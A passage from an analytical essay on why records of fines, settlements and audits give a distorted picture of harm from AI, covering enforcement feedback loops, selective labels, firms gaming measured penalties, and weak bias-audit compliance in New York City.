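| 10% | $0 | $200,000 |

An injured person might settle for $900,000 if she has the company's internal emails and for $100,000 if she has only her own account of what happened, though her injury is the same in both cases. Since it is often hard to prove what an AI model did, settlements over AI may be small even when the injuries are serious.

The cases that reach trial are not typical either. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). If the claimant above thinks she has a 70% chance and the company thinks she has 40%, she will want at least $600,000 and the company will offer at most $500,000, so they go to court. Such disagreements are most likely when the outcome is uncertain, so clear cases tend to settle. Priest and Klein inferred that claimants would win about half of all trials, regardless of how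 strong most claims were.

That prediction assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake. An AI company may have more to lose than the person suing it, because a defeat could encourage many other claims. That gives the company a reason to settle the cases it would probably lose and fight the rest. If so, companies will win most AI trials, which will make their products look safer than they are.

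A settlement usually contains no finding that anyone suffered harm. A US judge who approves a class settlement asks whether it is fair to the people it covers, given the risk that they would lose at trial. The judge does not have to calculate each person's losses.

The Meta case ended in a court judgment whose terms the company and the state had already agreed. According to Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent*, Meta did not admit any violation. Texas had sought up to $25,000 for each violation of its biometrics law and claimed that Meta had captured the data of millions of people. At that maximum, one violation for each of one million people would have come to $25 billion, nearly 18 times the settlement, but neither figure is an estimate of what the Texans lost.

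### Annulled fines

Courts can cancel a fine without deciding whether the company did anything wrong. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2, 2024. The authority alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without a legal basis and had failed to check users' ages. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026.

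The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where that base is. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, so the court held that Italy's authority should have handed the case over.

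The court did not decide whether OpenAI's conduct was a violation, though Surfshark takes the annulment as a sign that what regulators consider a violation may not hold up in court. It is unclear whether anyone will decide that question. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, but *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, doubts that Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there.

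The same month, a Luxembourg court annulled an even larger fine of €746 million, which the country's regulator had imposed on Amazon in 2021 over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. A dataset that leaves out annulled fines would omit €761 million from these two cases, though neither court found that the company had behaved lawfully.

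### Liability that nobody can collect

Other fines stand but remain unpaid. Surfshark reports that Clearview AI had paid none of its four European fines by June 2026 because it argues that European regulators have no authority over a company with no presence there. These four fines and OpenAI's annulled one make up half of the ten cases on Surfshark's list, and none of the five had brought in any money. Removing them would halve the number of cases but reduce the $3.5 billion total by only about 3%.

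A company may also be unable to pay. Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Families had sued it over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits were only part of the problem, because by August the company was also losing $8–9 million a month, according to court documents cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

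Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In the auction that followed, a buyer bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to a report on the auction in The News International (2026). If the court approves both sales, they will bring in about $45 million in cash.

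If families won $200 million in court and had to share that $45 million with creditors who were owed $50 million, in proportion to what each was owed, everyone would get 18 cents on the dollar and the families would receive $36 million. The families could get more, because insurers or another defendant might pay, or less, because some creditors have priority and bankruptcy is expensive. Families who foresee collecting only part of an award may also settle for less.

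### Where amounts are informative

Amounts are most informative when a court or regulator orders a company to repay losses that individuals have proved. The savings app Hello Digit used a faulty algorithm that overdrew customers' bank accounts. Anand reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined it $2.7 million in 2022 and ordered it to pay the reimbursement requests it had denied. The fine was a punishment, but the reimbursements correspond to fees that customers had paid. If one savings app had to repay an average of $10 per customer and another $40, it would be reasonable to conclude that the second had cost those customers more on average.

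Comparing awards works only within one type of harm. A court can add up bank fees, but it has no comparable way to calculate the value of a reputation or of a parent's grief, so awards for these depend heavily on custom. Even awards for the same type of harm can mislead. Compensation for a death often includes the income the person would have earned, so a well-paid adult's family may receive more than a child's. A researcher would also have to remove punitive damages, and the remaining awards would cover only people who thought their losses were worth pursuing. If customers who lost $5 never asked for it back, the average repayment will overstate the typical loss, and total repayments will understate total losses.

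## How past cases steer the search for new ones

Past sanctions of any size influence where regulators look next. An agency that has won several cases against lenders has staff who understand lending software and a legal argument that has already worked. It cannot pursue every company, so another lender is an attractive choice.

Past cases can also steer the search in less visible ways. Some agencies use them to train software that predicts which companies are breaking the law. The categories on complaint forms are also likely to reflect problems the agency already knows about. If a form offers "data breach" and "unwanted marketing" but nothing about automated decisions, a rejected job applicant has to tick "other", and a count by category won't show that her complaint was about an automated decision. Similarly, in New York City, most of the State Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools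 never became complaints about hiring tools.

In each case, extra attention to lenders produces extra cases against lenders, which then seem to confirm that lenders deserved the attention.

### An urn model of inspections

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop mathematically. Its model of police patrols works just as well for a regulator that inspects two sectors, A and B. Suppose 10% of the companies in each sector are harming people. Each of the regulator's past cases is represented by a ball in an urn, and by chance the urn starts with two balls for A and one for B.

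1. The regulator draws a ball at random, puts it back, and inspects a company in that sector.
2. If the inspector finds harm, the regulator adds another ball for that sector. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.
3. The regulator repeats these steps for the next inspection.

Consider the first inspection that finds harm. There is a two-thirds chance that it took place in A, which raises A's share of the balls to 3/4. There is a one-third chance that it took place in B, which lowers A's share to 2/4. On average, A's share after this find is

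(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3

which is where it started. The same calculation applies to every later find, so A's expected share is still two thirds after a million inspections.

That is an average over many possible histories. In any single history, A's share moves around at first and then settles, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting balls, so more data makes the regulator's estimate steadier but no more accurate. With two balls against one, the final share follows a Beta(2,1) distribution, in which the chance of ending below any share x is x². A therefore has a 75% chance of ending up with more than half the inspections and a 19% chance of more than 90%. The chance that its share settles between 45% and 55%, close to the correct answer, is only 10%.

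The result is more extreme if the sectors differ slightly. If harm occurs at 10% of companies in A and 11% in B, B eventually receives practically all the inspections, although it has only 52% of the harm. But when the rates are this close, the shift is very slow. In the long run, halving the ratio of A balls to B balls takes about 2,000 times as many cases, which is more than any regulator will ever have.

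The drift can be much faster when the rates are further apart and old cases drop out of the urn. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The area with the higher estimate should have received 56.7% of the police, but in simulations of 1,000 days it ended up with nearly all of them.

### Correcting for where inspectors looked

The urn is misleading because it reflects the number of harms found but not the number of inspections it took to find them. To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose that the regulator draw a second ball after finding harm and record the find only if that ball belongs to the other sector. If two thirds of the balls are for A, a find in A has a one-third chance of being recorded, and a find in B has a two-thirds chance. The table applies this to 900 inspections.

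| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 600 | 300 |
| Harms found | 60 | 30 |
| Share of finds recorded | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Finds recorded | 20 | 20 |

With this correction, the urn moves towards equal shares, or towards the true ratio if the sectors differ. A regulator that wants to keep all its evidence can instead give each find less weight the more often it inspects that sector. In this example, that means comparing 60 finds in 600 inspections with 30 in 300, a rate of 10% in both sectors.

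The regulator can make this correction only if it keeps a record of inspections that found nothing. A researcher who has only a public list of fines cannot make it, because the list omits those inspections. The method also fails for a sector that nobody inspects, because there are no inspection results to weight.

*Beyond Ads* (2021), a paper on algorithms in public policy, notes that inspectors vary in how they judge workplaces, mines, nursing homes and nuclear plants. Software trained on their findings may therefore send more inspections to places with the strictest inspectors. If A's inspectors record twice as many violations as B's at equally bad companies, A will still look twice as bad after the correction.

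### Drug policing in Oakland

The best-known illustration of the loop with real data is a study of drug policing by Lum and Isaac (2016), *To predict and serve?*. They tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a company whose software forecasts where crime will happen from the type, place and time of past crimes. They chose drug offences because public health surveys measure drug use independently of the police.

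Lum and Isaac estimated the number of drug users in each part of Oakland by combining a 2011 national survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. They then compared these estimates with police records from 2010. Two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimated drug use was spread much more evenly.

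They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged areas that the records already over-represented. The extra policing would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, though estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

This shows only that the algorithm reproduced a bias in its data. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then assigned an increasingly high probability to most crime being in the targeted areas. Since the 20% was an assumption, the simulation can show how a feedback loop would arise but not how strong a real one would be.

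No officers patrolled according to these forecasts. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and Motherboard's *Minority Retort* describes why Oakland's police rejected predictive policing. Critics also objected that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. Her better answer is that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates. Even if the police started with representative data, finding extra crime in targeted areas would make it unrepresentative.

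A later study by Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It found feedback loops both with PredPol's algorithm and with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes, so the loop does not require sophisticated software. PredPol was fairer than hot-spot policing on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some settings the extra police went to white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

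Semsar and colleagues also discuss a randomised trial from 2018, which found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. The trial provides some of the few data from real policing, but it does not rule out a feedback loop, because the analysts may have had similar biases and the trial did not measure whether patrols became more concentrated over time.

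### The selective labels problem

A regulator would have difficulty catching such errors by testing its software before using it, because it knows whether a company broke the law only if somebody examined that company. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released him.

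D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. When the software and a loan officer disagreed, repayment data showed who was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused applicants had no loan to repay.

The invented example below shows how badly this could mislead a regulator that tests software on its past inspections.

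| Companies | Offenders | Offenders the software flags | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected in the past | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Never inspected | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All | 500 | 130 | 26% |

The regulator can calculate only the first row, so it will think the software catches 90% of offenders. Doctors face a similar problem when only patients who already seem ill get a definitive test. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), earlier research found that testing a medical model only on such patients can give a badly biased estimate of how it will perform in practice.

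The two problems combine once the software is in use. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses systems in which a model's scores determine which outcomes people observe, and those outcomes then help train the next model. If the first version scores a sector as low-risk, there will be little evidence from that sector to correct the second version.

D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that can solve part of this problem with a randomised trial. Suppose an agency divides similar companies at random between staff who have the software and staff who do not. If the staff with the software find ten more offenders, they have also missed about ten fewer. The agency can therefore learn whether the software helps its staff without knowing how many offenders either group missed.

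It is harder to learn how well the software would choose by itself. Suppose it would pick 100 companies to inspect. Staff have already inspected 60 of them and found 20 offenders. The other 40 could all be offenders or all be innocent, so the software's hit rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. This range widens as the software's choices differ more from the staff's.

### Regulators that use AI

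Several US agencies use software to choose whom to investigate. *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes tools at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One looks for possible accounting fraud among more than 7,000 companies, using indicators that include past enforcement actions. Another sorts investment advisers into high, medium and low priority. SEC staff trained it on advisers the agency had previously referred for enforcement.

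If nobody noticed a kind of misconduct in the past, such a tool has no examples of it to learn from. The report warns that training on past enforcement could confine future cases to a narrow subset of violations, and cites the research on predictive policing. This is evidence that the conditions for a loop exist, but the report did not measure whether one had developed. SEC staff also review the results and consider other information before acting, which could weaken a loop unless they miss the same kinds of misconduct as the software.

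A second report to the Conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), compares the problem to a general preparing for the last war, since companies change their methods while the software learns from earlier cases. The report also gives a reason to use such tools anyway, which is that a pilot project at the Environmental Protection Agency improved the detection of violations of a waste law by 47%. That gain is large, but it concerns violations that inspectors found, so it does not show whether they missed more of another kind.

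In *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), ACUS advises agencies to consider bias, the completeness of their data, and how developers train and test the tools, but it does not mention feedback loops. An agency could follow this advice by checking its inspection records for mistakes without asking whether earlier versions of the software had determined which companies appeared in them.

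### Regulators of AI

The evidence is even weaker for agencies that regulate AI companies. The argument that their past cases create a feedback loop is mostly inferred from policing and from how other regulators work. Testing it would require several years of an agency's inspection records, including inspections that found nothing, and an independent estimate of harm in the areas it seldom inspected.

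AI washing, in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do, may be an example. The Fraud in America podcast episode *AI and SEC Enforcement Priorities* presents recent settlements over AI washing, along with other misuse of AI, as part of a trend that is reshaping the SEC's priorities. This claim comes from a description of an interview with a lawyer, not a study. Even if it is right, the SEC may be responding to a real increase in false claims. The process would be circular only if the settlements themselves led the SEC to search harder for AI washing than its prevalence justified.

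New York City's law on hiring tools offers better evidence, though of a loop that keeps the number of cases low. The city's enforcement agency had received few complaints and found few violations, so it saw no sign of a widespread problem and declined to search more actively. The low count helped to justify the approach that had produced it. This is only one episode, and the agency's new leadership may break the pattern.

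### Information from outside

But regulators also learn from victims' complaints, journalists' investigations and documents leaked by employees, even about companies they have never inspected. If enough of this information reaches them, they should notice harms in sectors they have neglected.

The urn model partly supports this reply. Suppose sectors A and B are equally harmful, their victims are equally likely to complain, and the regulator gives complaints as much weight as the harms it finds itself. A's initial lead then disappears, and each sector ends up with half the inspections. If B is twice as harmful as A, it should receive 67% of the inspections, but Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it 73%. Without complaints, B would eventually receive nearly all of them.

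These figures assume that victims in both sectors complain at the same rate. If the sectors are equally harmful but A's victims are twice as likely to complain, the same formula gives A two thirds of the inspections, whatever the urn contained at the start. Using complaints therefore removes the error caused by the regulator's old records but introduces a new one when complaint rates differ.

Simulations with more realistic data give similar results. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, used surveys from Bogotá on how often people in each district suffer crimes and report them. Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with much crime but little reporting, towards districts where victims reported more. In a simulation of Baltimore, police became more concentrated over time even when residents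 reported 40% of crimes.

Complaints also depend partly on past enforcement, since people are more likely to complain about something if they have heard of someone winning a case over it. Regulators can ignore complaints, too. Karanicolas recounts how automated systems in Arkansas, Idaho and elsewhere drastically cut care for housebound patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. The patients' complaints achieved nothing until legal aid and civil liberties groups took the agencies to court.

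Outside information probably weakens the loop most for harms that victims can recognise, such as a wrongly blocked bank account. For hidden harms, regulators depend more on whistleblowers and journalists. An employee might reveal that a hiring model ranks women lower, which no applicant could have discovered alone. But one leak does not show how common the problem is. If the regulator then opens ten cases in that industry, next year's record will make the industry look worse than others that have the same problem but no leak.

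## How firms respond to what gets sanctioned

Companies also study past sanctions. When one company pays a large fine, others check whether they are doing the same thing, and their lawyers and insurers tell them what to change. Sanctions are supposed to work this way. But a company has limited staff and money for safety, so work on a sanctioned harm can take the place of work on another. A company can also make itself harder to sanction without becoming safer. In both cases, its record of sanctions improves more than its safety does.

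### The multitask model

The standard economic model of this problem comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which opens with a dispute over teachers' pay. If schools pay teachers according to their students' test scores, the teachers may work harder, but they may also stop teaching creative thinking, which the tests do not measure, to drill the basic skills that are tested.

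In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. Suppose an extra hour on the measured task is worth B₁ to the employer but takes s hours away from the unmeasured task, where each hour is worth B₂. Leaving out a term for risk, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

best bonus = B₁ − s × B₂

For example, an extra hour of drilling might be worth $50 to a school but take half an hour away from creative thinking, which is worth $60 an hour. The school should pay a bonus of $20 instead of $50, because the lost creative thinking is worth $30. If the drilling displaced a full hour of creative thinking, the loss would exceed the gain by $10, and the school would do better to pay no bonus.

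This holds only if teachers are willing to do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, since otherwise the bonus has nothing to displace. The two tasks must also compete for the teachers' time. If teaching grammar instead makes it easier to teach essay writing, s is negative and the best bonus is more than $50.

Suppose a company wants to avoid penalties, and its staff can reduce two kinds of harm, X and Y, measured in units that are equally bad. In one month, an employee can remove 10 units of X or 40 units of Y. The company expects to pay €1,000 in penalties for each unit of X but only €100 for each unit of Y, perhaps because victims of Y seldom find out what happened to them. A month of work on X therefore saves the company €10,000, while a month on Y saves €4,000.

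In the table, the company starts with 100 units of X and 400 of Y, and every sanction is a €10,000 fine. The company then moves five staff-months from Y to X. X falls by 50 units, which saves €50,000, and Y rises by 200 units, which costs €20,000. The company is €30,000 better off, but total harm has risen by 150 units.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Units of X | 100 | 50 |
| Units of Y | 400 | 600 |
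| Total harm | 500 | 650 |
| Expected fines | 14 | 11 |
| Expected penalties | €140,000 | €110,000 |

Penalties have fallen by 21% and harm has risen by 30%. Sorting the fines by type might hint at the problem, because expected fines for Y rise from four to six. But a change that small could easily be chance, and if Y never led to fines, sorting them would give no hint.

Penalties do not have to match harm exactly for the company to make the right choice. Because an employee can remove four times as much Y as X, the company will prefer to work on Y unless the penalty for a unit of X is more than four times as high as the penalty for a unit of Y. In the example it is ten times as high. If regulators set each fine at the harm divided by the probability of catching it, the expected penalty per unit would be the same for both, and the company would put its staff on Y.

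The example illustrates *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before the company reacted, a drop in its fines would probably have meant it was doing less harm, but afterwards its fines and the harm it did moved in opposite directions.

Goodhart's law also covers plain cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Drilling basic skills at the expense of creative thinking at least teaches those skills, but handing out the answers teaches nothing. Companies can likewise reduce the harms that get sanctioned at the expense of preventing others, or they can make the sanctioned harms harder to see.

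### What companies tell investors

Testing the model directly would require data on how much each AI company spends on preventing each kind of harm, which companies seldom publish. The closest large study examines what companies tell investors. Companies registered with the SEC, the US securities regulator, must disclose any risk a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements.

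In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these disclosures with the harm that companies' AI systems later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. They used language models, whose answers agreed closely with a human coder's, to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. They could then check whether the company had warned investors about the incident's type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so by its next regular filing.

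| Incidents | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type disclosed by the next filing |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 62% | 67% |
| Social system harms | 1% | 2% |
| All 1,901 incidents | 45% | 50% |

System failures include false outputs, malfunctions and security flaws. Social system harms include disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and the concentration of power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had an incident of each kind in November 2024. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned of in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of risk Alphabet did not mention in its filings before or after the incident.

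The gap is too large to be explained by which companies had which incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. If companies disclosed risks without regard to the incidents they had, about 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms would have matched an earlier disclosure. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. Among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, the gap was still 52 percentage points.

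Allmendinger and colleagues explain the gap by whether the people harmed can cost the company money. A person harmed by a faulty product can sue or stop buying it, but disinformation affects the public at large and rarely gives any one person a legal claim. Fraud fits this explanation fairly well. Filings omitted the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents. In most of these, somebody else had misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

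Company size may explain some of the omissions instead. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type for only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of its 72, even though some of these incidents injured workers or let down customers who could complain. An injury that would alarm investors in a small company may be too minor to matter to investors in Amazon.

Disclosure rules also explain part of the gap. SEC filings exist to protect investors, so companies have no reason to report a harm that costs them nothing. The study therefore shows which harms companies consider risks to themselves, but not how much they spend on preventing those harms. A company could employ hundreds of people to fight disinformation without mentioning it to investors, or warn of chatbot errors every year and do nothing to reduce them.

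Warnings can become less informative once companies feel they have to give them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies that disclosed a cybersecurity risk used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it. Something similar may be happening with AI. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved.

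Companies can quickly change what they count as a risk. Before 2024, filings omitted the risk type in 85% of incidents in which AI demeaned or stereotyped a group of people, compared with 3% since then. The change followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with new rules in Europe and the United States, and the data don't show which of these caused it. For social system harms, the share omitted fell only from 99% to 96%.

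### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish a bias audit of its hiring tool, but does not require the tool to pass. A bad result can still cause the employer legal trouble under other anti-discrimination laws. The employer can respond by making the tool fairer, but there are cheaper ways to avoid that trouble.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023, a few months after enforcement of the law began. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found that 18 employers (5%) had posted audits and 13 (3%) had posted notices telling applicants about the tools. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

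Some of these employers may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways the law does not cover, so the figures do not show that 95% broke the law. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that a company that gives an AI score the same weight as a couple of other factors does not have to publish anything. Outsiders cannot check how much weight the score actually gets. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

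Some of these employers may have changed how they hire to stay outside the law. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Such a change reduces discrimination only if the tool was more biased than the people who now do its work.

The published audits were surprisingly favourable. They report an *impact ratio* for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits (2.3%) were below 0.8.

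Wright and colleagues suspect that employers kept unfavourable audits to themselves, and the incentives make this plausible. An employer that doesn't publish risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or at most about $550,000 a year, while publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit that could cost much more. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer also took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

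None of this proves that employers withheld bad results, and a larger collection of audits seems at first to be evidence that they didn't. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers were evidently willing to publish an unflattering result.

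But the two results are closer than they look, because one is a share of ratios and the other is a share of audits. The reports that Wright and colleagues analysed had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one. The larger collection covers only employers that published their audits, including about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, so it cannot show what the unpublished audits contained.

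An employer can publish an audit without anyone having examined how the tool treats applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that gave made-up applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores will usually make a tool look fair, however it treats real applicants. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

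Companies covered by Local Law 144 respond to sanctions they fear rather than to sanctions under the law itself. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced it, and the State Comptroller later called the city's enforcement ineffective. Even so, if employers publish only their favourable audits, applicants lose the statistics they would need to sue over the worst tools, and those tools may then lead to fewer discrimination lawsuits than better ones.

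### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Nobody outside a company can see what the missing audits of its hiring tools would have shown. Air pollution is easier to check because satellites can measure it when the official monitors are off.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring stations measure particle pollution only once every six days, on dates it publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared 13 years of satellite data for monitored and unmonitored days. Little else runs on a six-day cycle, so any regular difference between those days is probably a response to the monitoring.

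Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The gap was more than 7% where recent levels had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero where the air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a station closed. These checks make it hard to attribute the gap to the weather or a flaw in the satellite data.

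Local governments seem to have helped. They face penalties if their area breaks the limit, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on a monitored day. The warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, protect health on any day but improve the official figures only on monitored days.

Unlike the response in the example of X and Y, this one did not increase total harm. Zou found that polluters cut back on monitored days without making up for it on the others, so people breathed slightly cleaner air overall. But the improvement looked larger in the official record than it was. If pollution is 100 on five days and 98.4 on the sixth, the only day the monitor runs, the average is 99.73. The true improvement is about 0.27%, but the monitor records 1.6%, six times as much.

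Switching off a pollution monitor when readings would be high has a similar effect. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors for strategically timed shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

An AI company can exploit a check in the same way if it knows when the check will happen or which data the auditor will use. Gerchick and colleagues describe a worry that auditors of hiring tools will choose the data or model version that gives the best-looking result. The pollution findings suggest that such behaviour is most likely when a company is close to a legal threshold, though they do not show how often it happens in AI. Wright and colleagues make the general point that measurements tend to become less reliable near the cut-off that people use to make a decision.

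### Courts that accept procedures as proof

Besides changing their own behaviour, companies can change what courts accept as obeying the law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that part of the law's content comes from the organisations it is supposed to control.

The process begins with a vague law, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without specifying in detail what employers had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Some of these reduced discrimination and many did little, but they became so common that lawyers and judges came to see them as signs of a fair employer.

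*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this account on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere existence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. By 1999, judges in more than 35% of trial-court opinions relied on at least one procedure without seriously examining whether it worked, up from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s.

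In Leopold v. Baccarat, decided in 2000, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the man she was accusing, and it did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these faults but ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same 1,024 opinions to study who won. Each procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a drop of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything, compared with about 70% for each procedure that a judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined procedure therefore helped employers almost as much as one found adequate. An employee's even chance of winning would fall to about 25% with one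 unexamined procedure and to about 23% with one found adequate.

Judges may sometimes have decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the procedure afterwards to support their decision. Krieger and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they doubt it explains the whole pattern. The association was stronger among liberal judges, who are generally more favourable to employees. It also held in rulings on whether to end a case before trial, where judges must not draw inferences against the employee.

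Rulings that favor employers for having formal procedures make the record of court cases misleading. Suppose two groups of employers discriminate equally often, but only one has formal procedures. Employees win 50 of 100 lawsuits against employers without procedures and 25 of 100 against employers with them. A researcher who uses rulings to measure discrimination will conclude that the procedures halve it. Lawyers will recommend the procedures because they help employers win, more employers will adopt them, and judges will find them even more normal.

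The same could happen with AI. The insurer Armilla already recommends documented tests as protection against liability, and employers could offer a published bias audit as proof that their software is fair. If judges accept such audits without asking what data the auditor used, an audit based on random scores could protect an employer as well as a careful audit would. But this is an extrapolation from older cases about human managers. A judge who hears competing expert evidence about a model may examine an audit more closely than judges in those cases examined grievance procedures.

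Some procedures do have an effect. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's book *Working Law*, examines when symbolic procedures might become effective. Krieger and colleagues say one condition is that someone outside holds the company to a concrete result. Agreements with the government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers in management. Diversity training and networking programmes did little and may have hurt some groups. A bias audit would probably be more useful if the employer had to reach a certain result rather than just post a document.

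### When the response reduces harm

Sanctions are meant to change how companies behave, so not every response is gaming. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries in US mines fell after mine operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. After independent researchers published gaps in the accuracy of facial analysis software between groups, the companies that sold it narrowed those gaps. In both cases, outsiders had measured something close to the harm itself, so the easiest way for a company to improve its published results was to reduce the harm.

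Companies have also changed their AI products after sanctions and public pressure. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement over an Illinois privacy law. That lawsuit was about consent, but the shutdown also ended any harm from Facebook identifying people wrongly. The settlement is the obvious explanation for the shutdown, though the timing does not prove it.

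Whether a firm's response reduces harm depends on a few facts that the record of sanctions does not include. The table uses the earlier example of a company that can work on X or Y to show how five responses would affect harm and expected penalties.

| Response | Change in total harm | Change in expected penalties |
|---|---|---|
| The company moves five staff-months from Y to X | +150 | −€30,000 |
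| It hires extra staff for five months of work on X | −50 | −€50,000 |
| It moves five staff-months from Y to X, and each month on X also removes 35 units of Y | −25 | −€47,500 |
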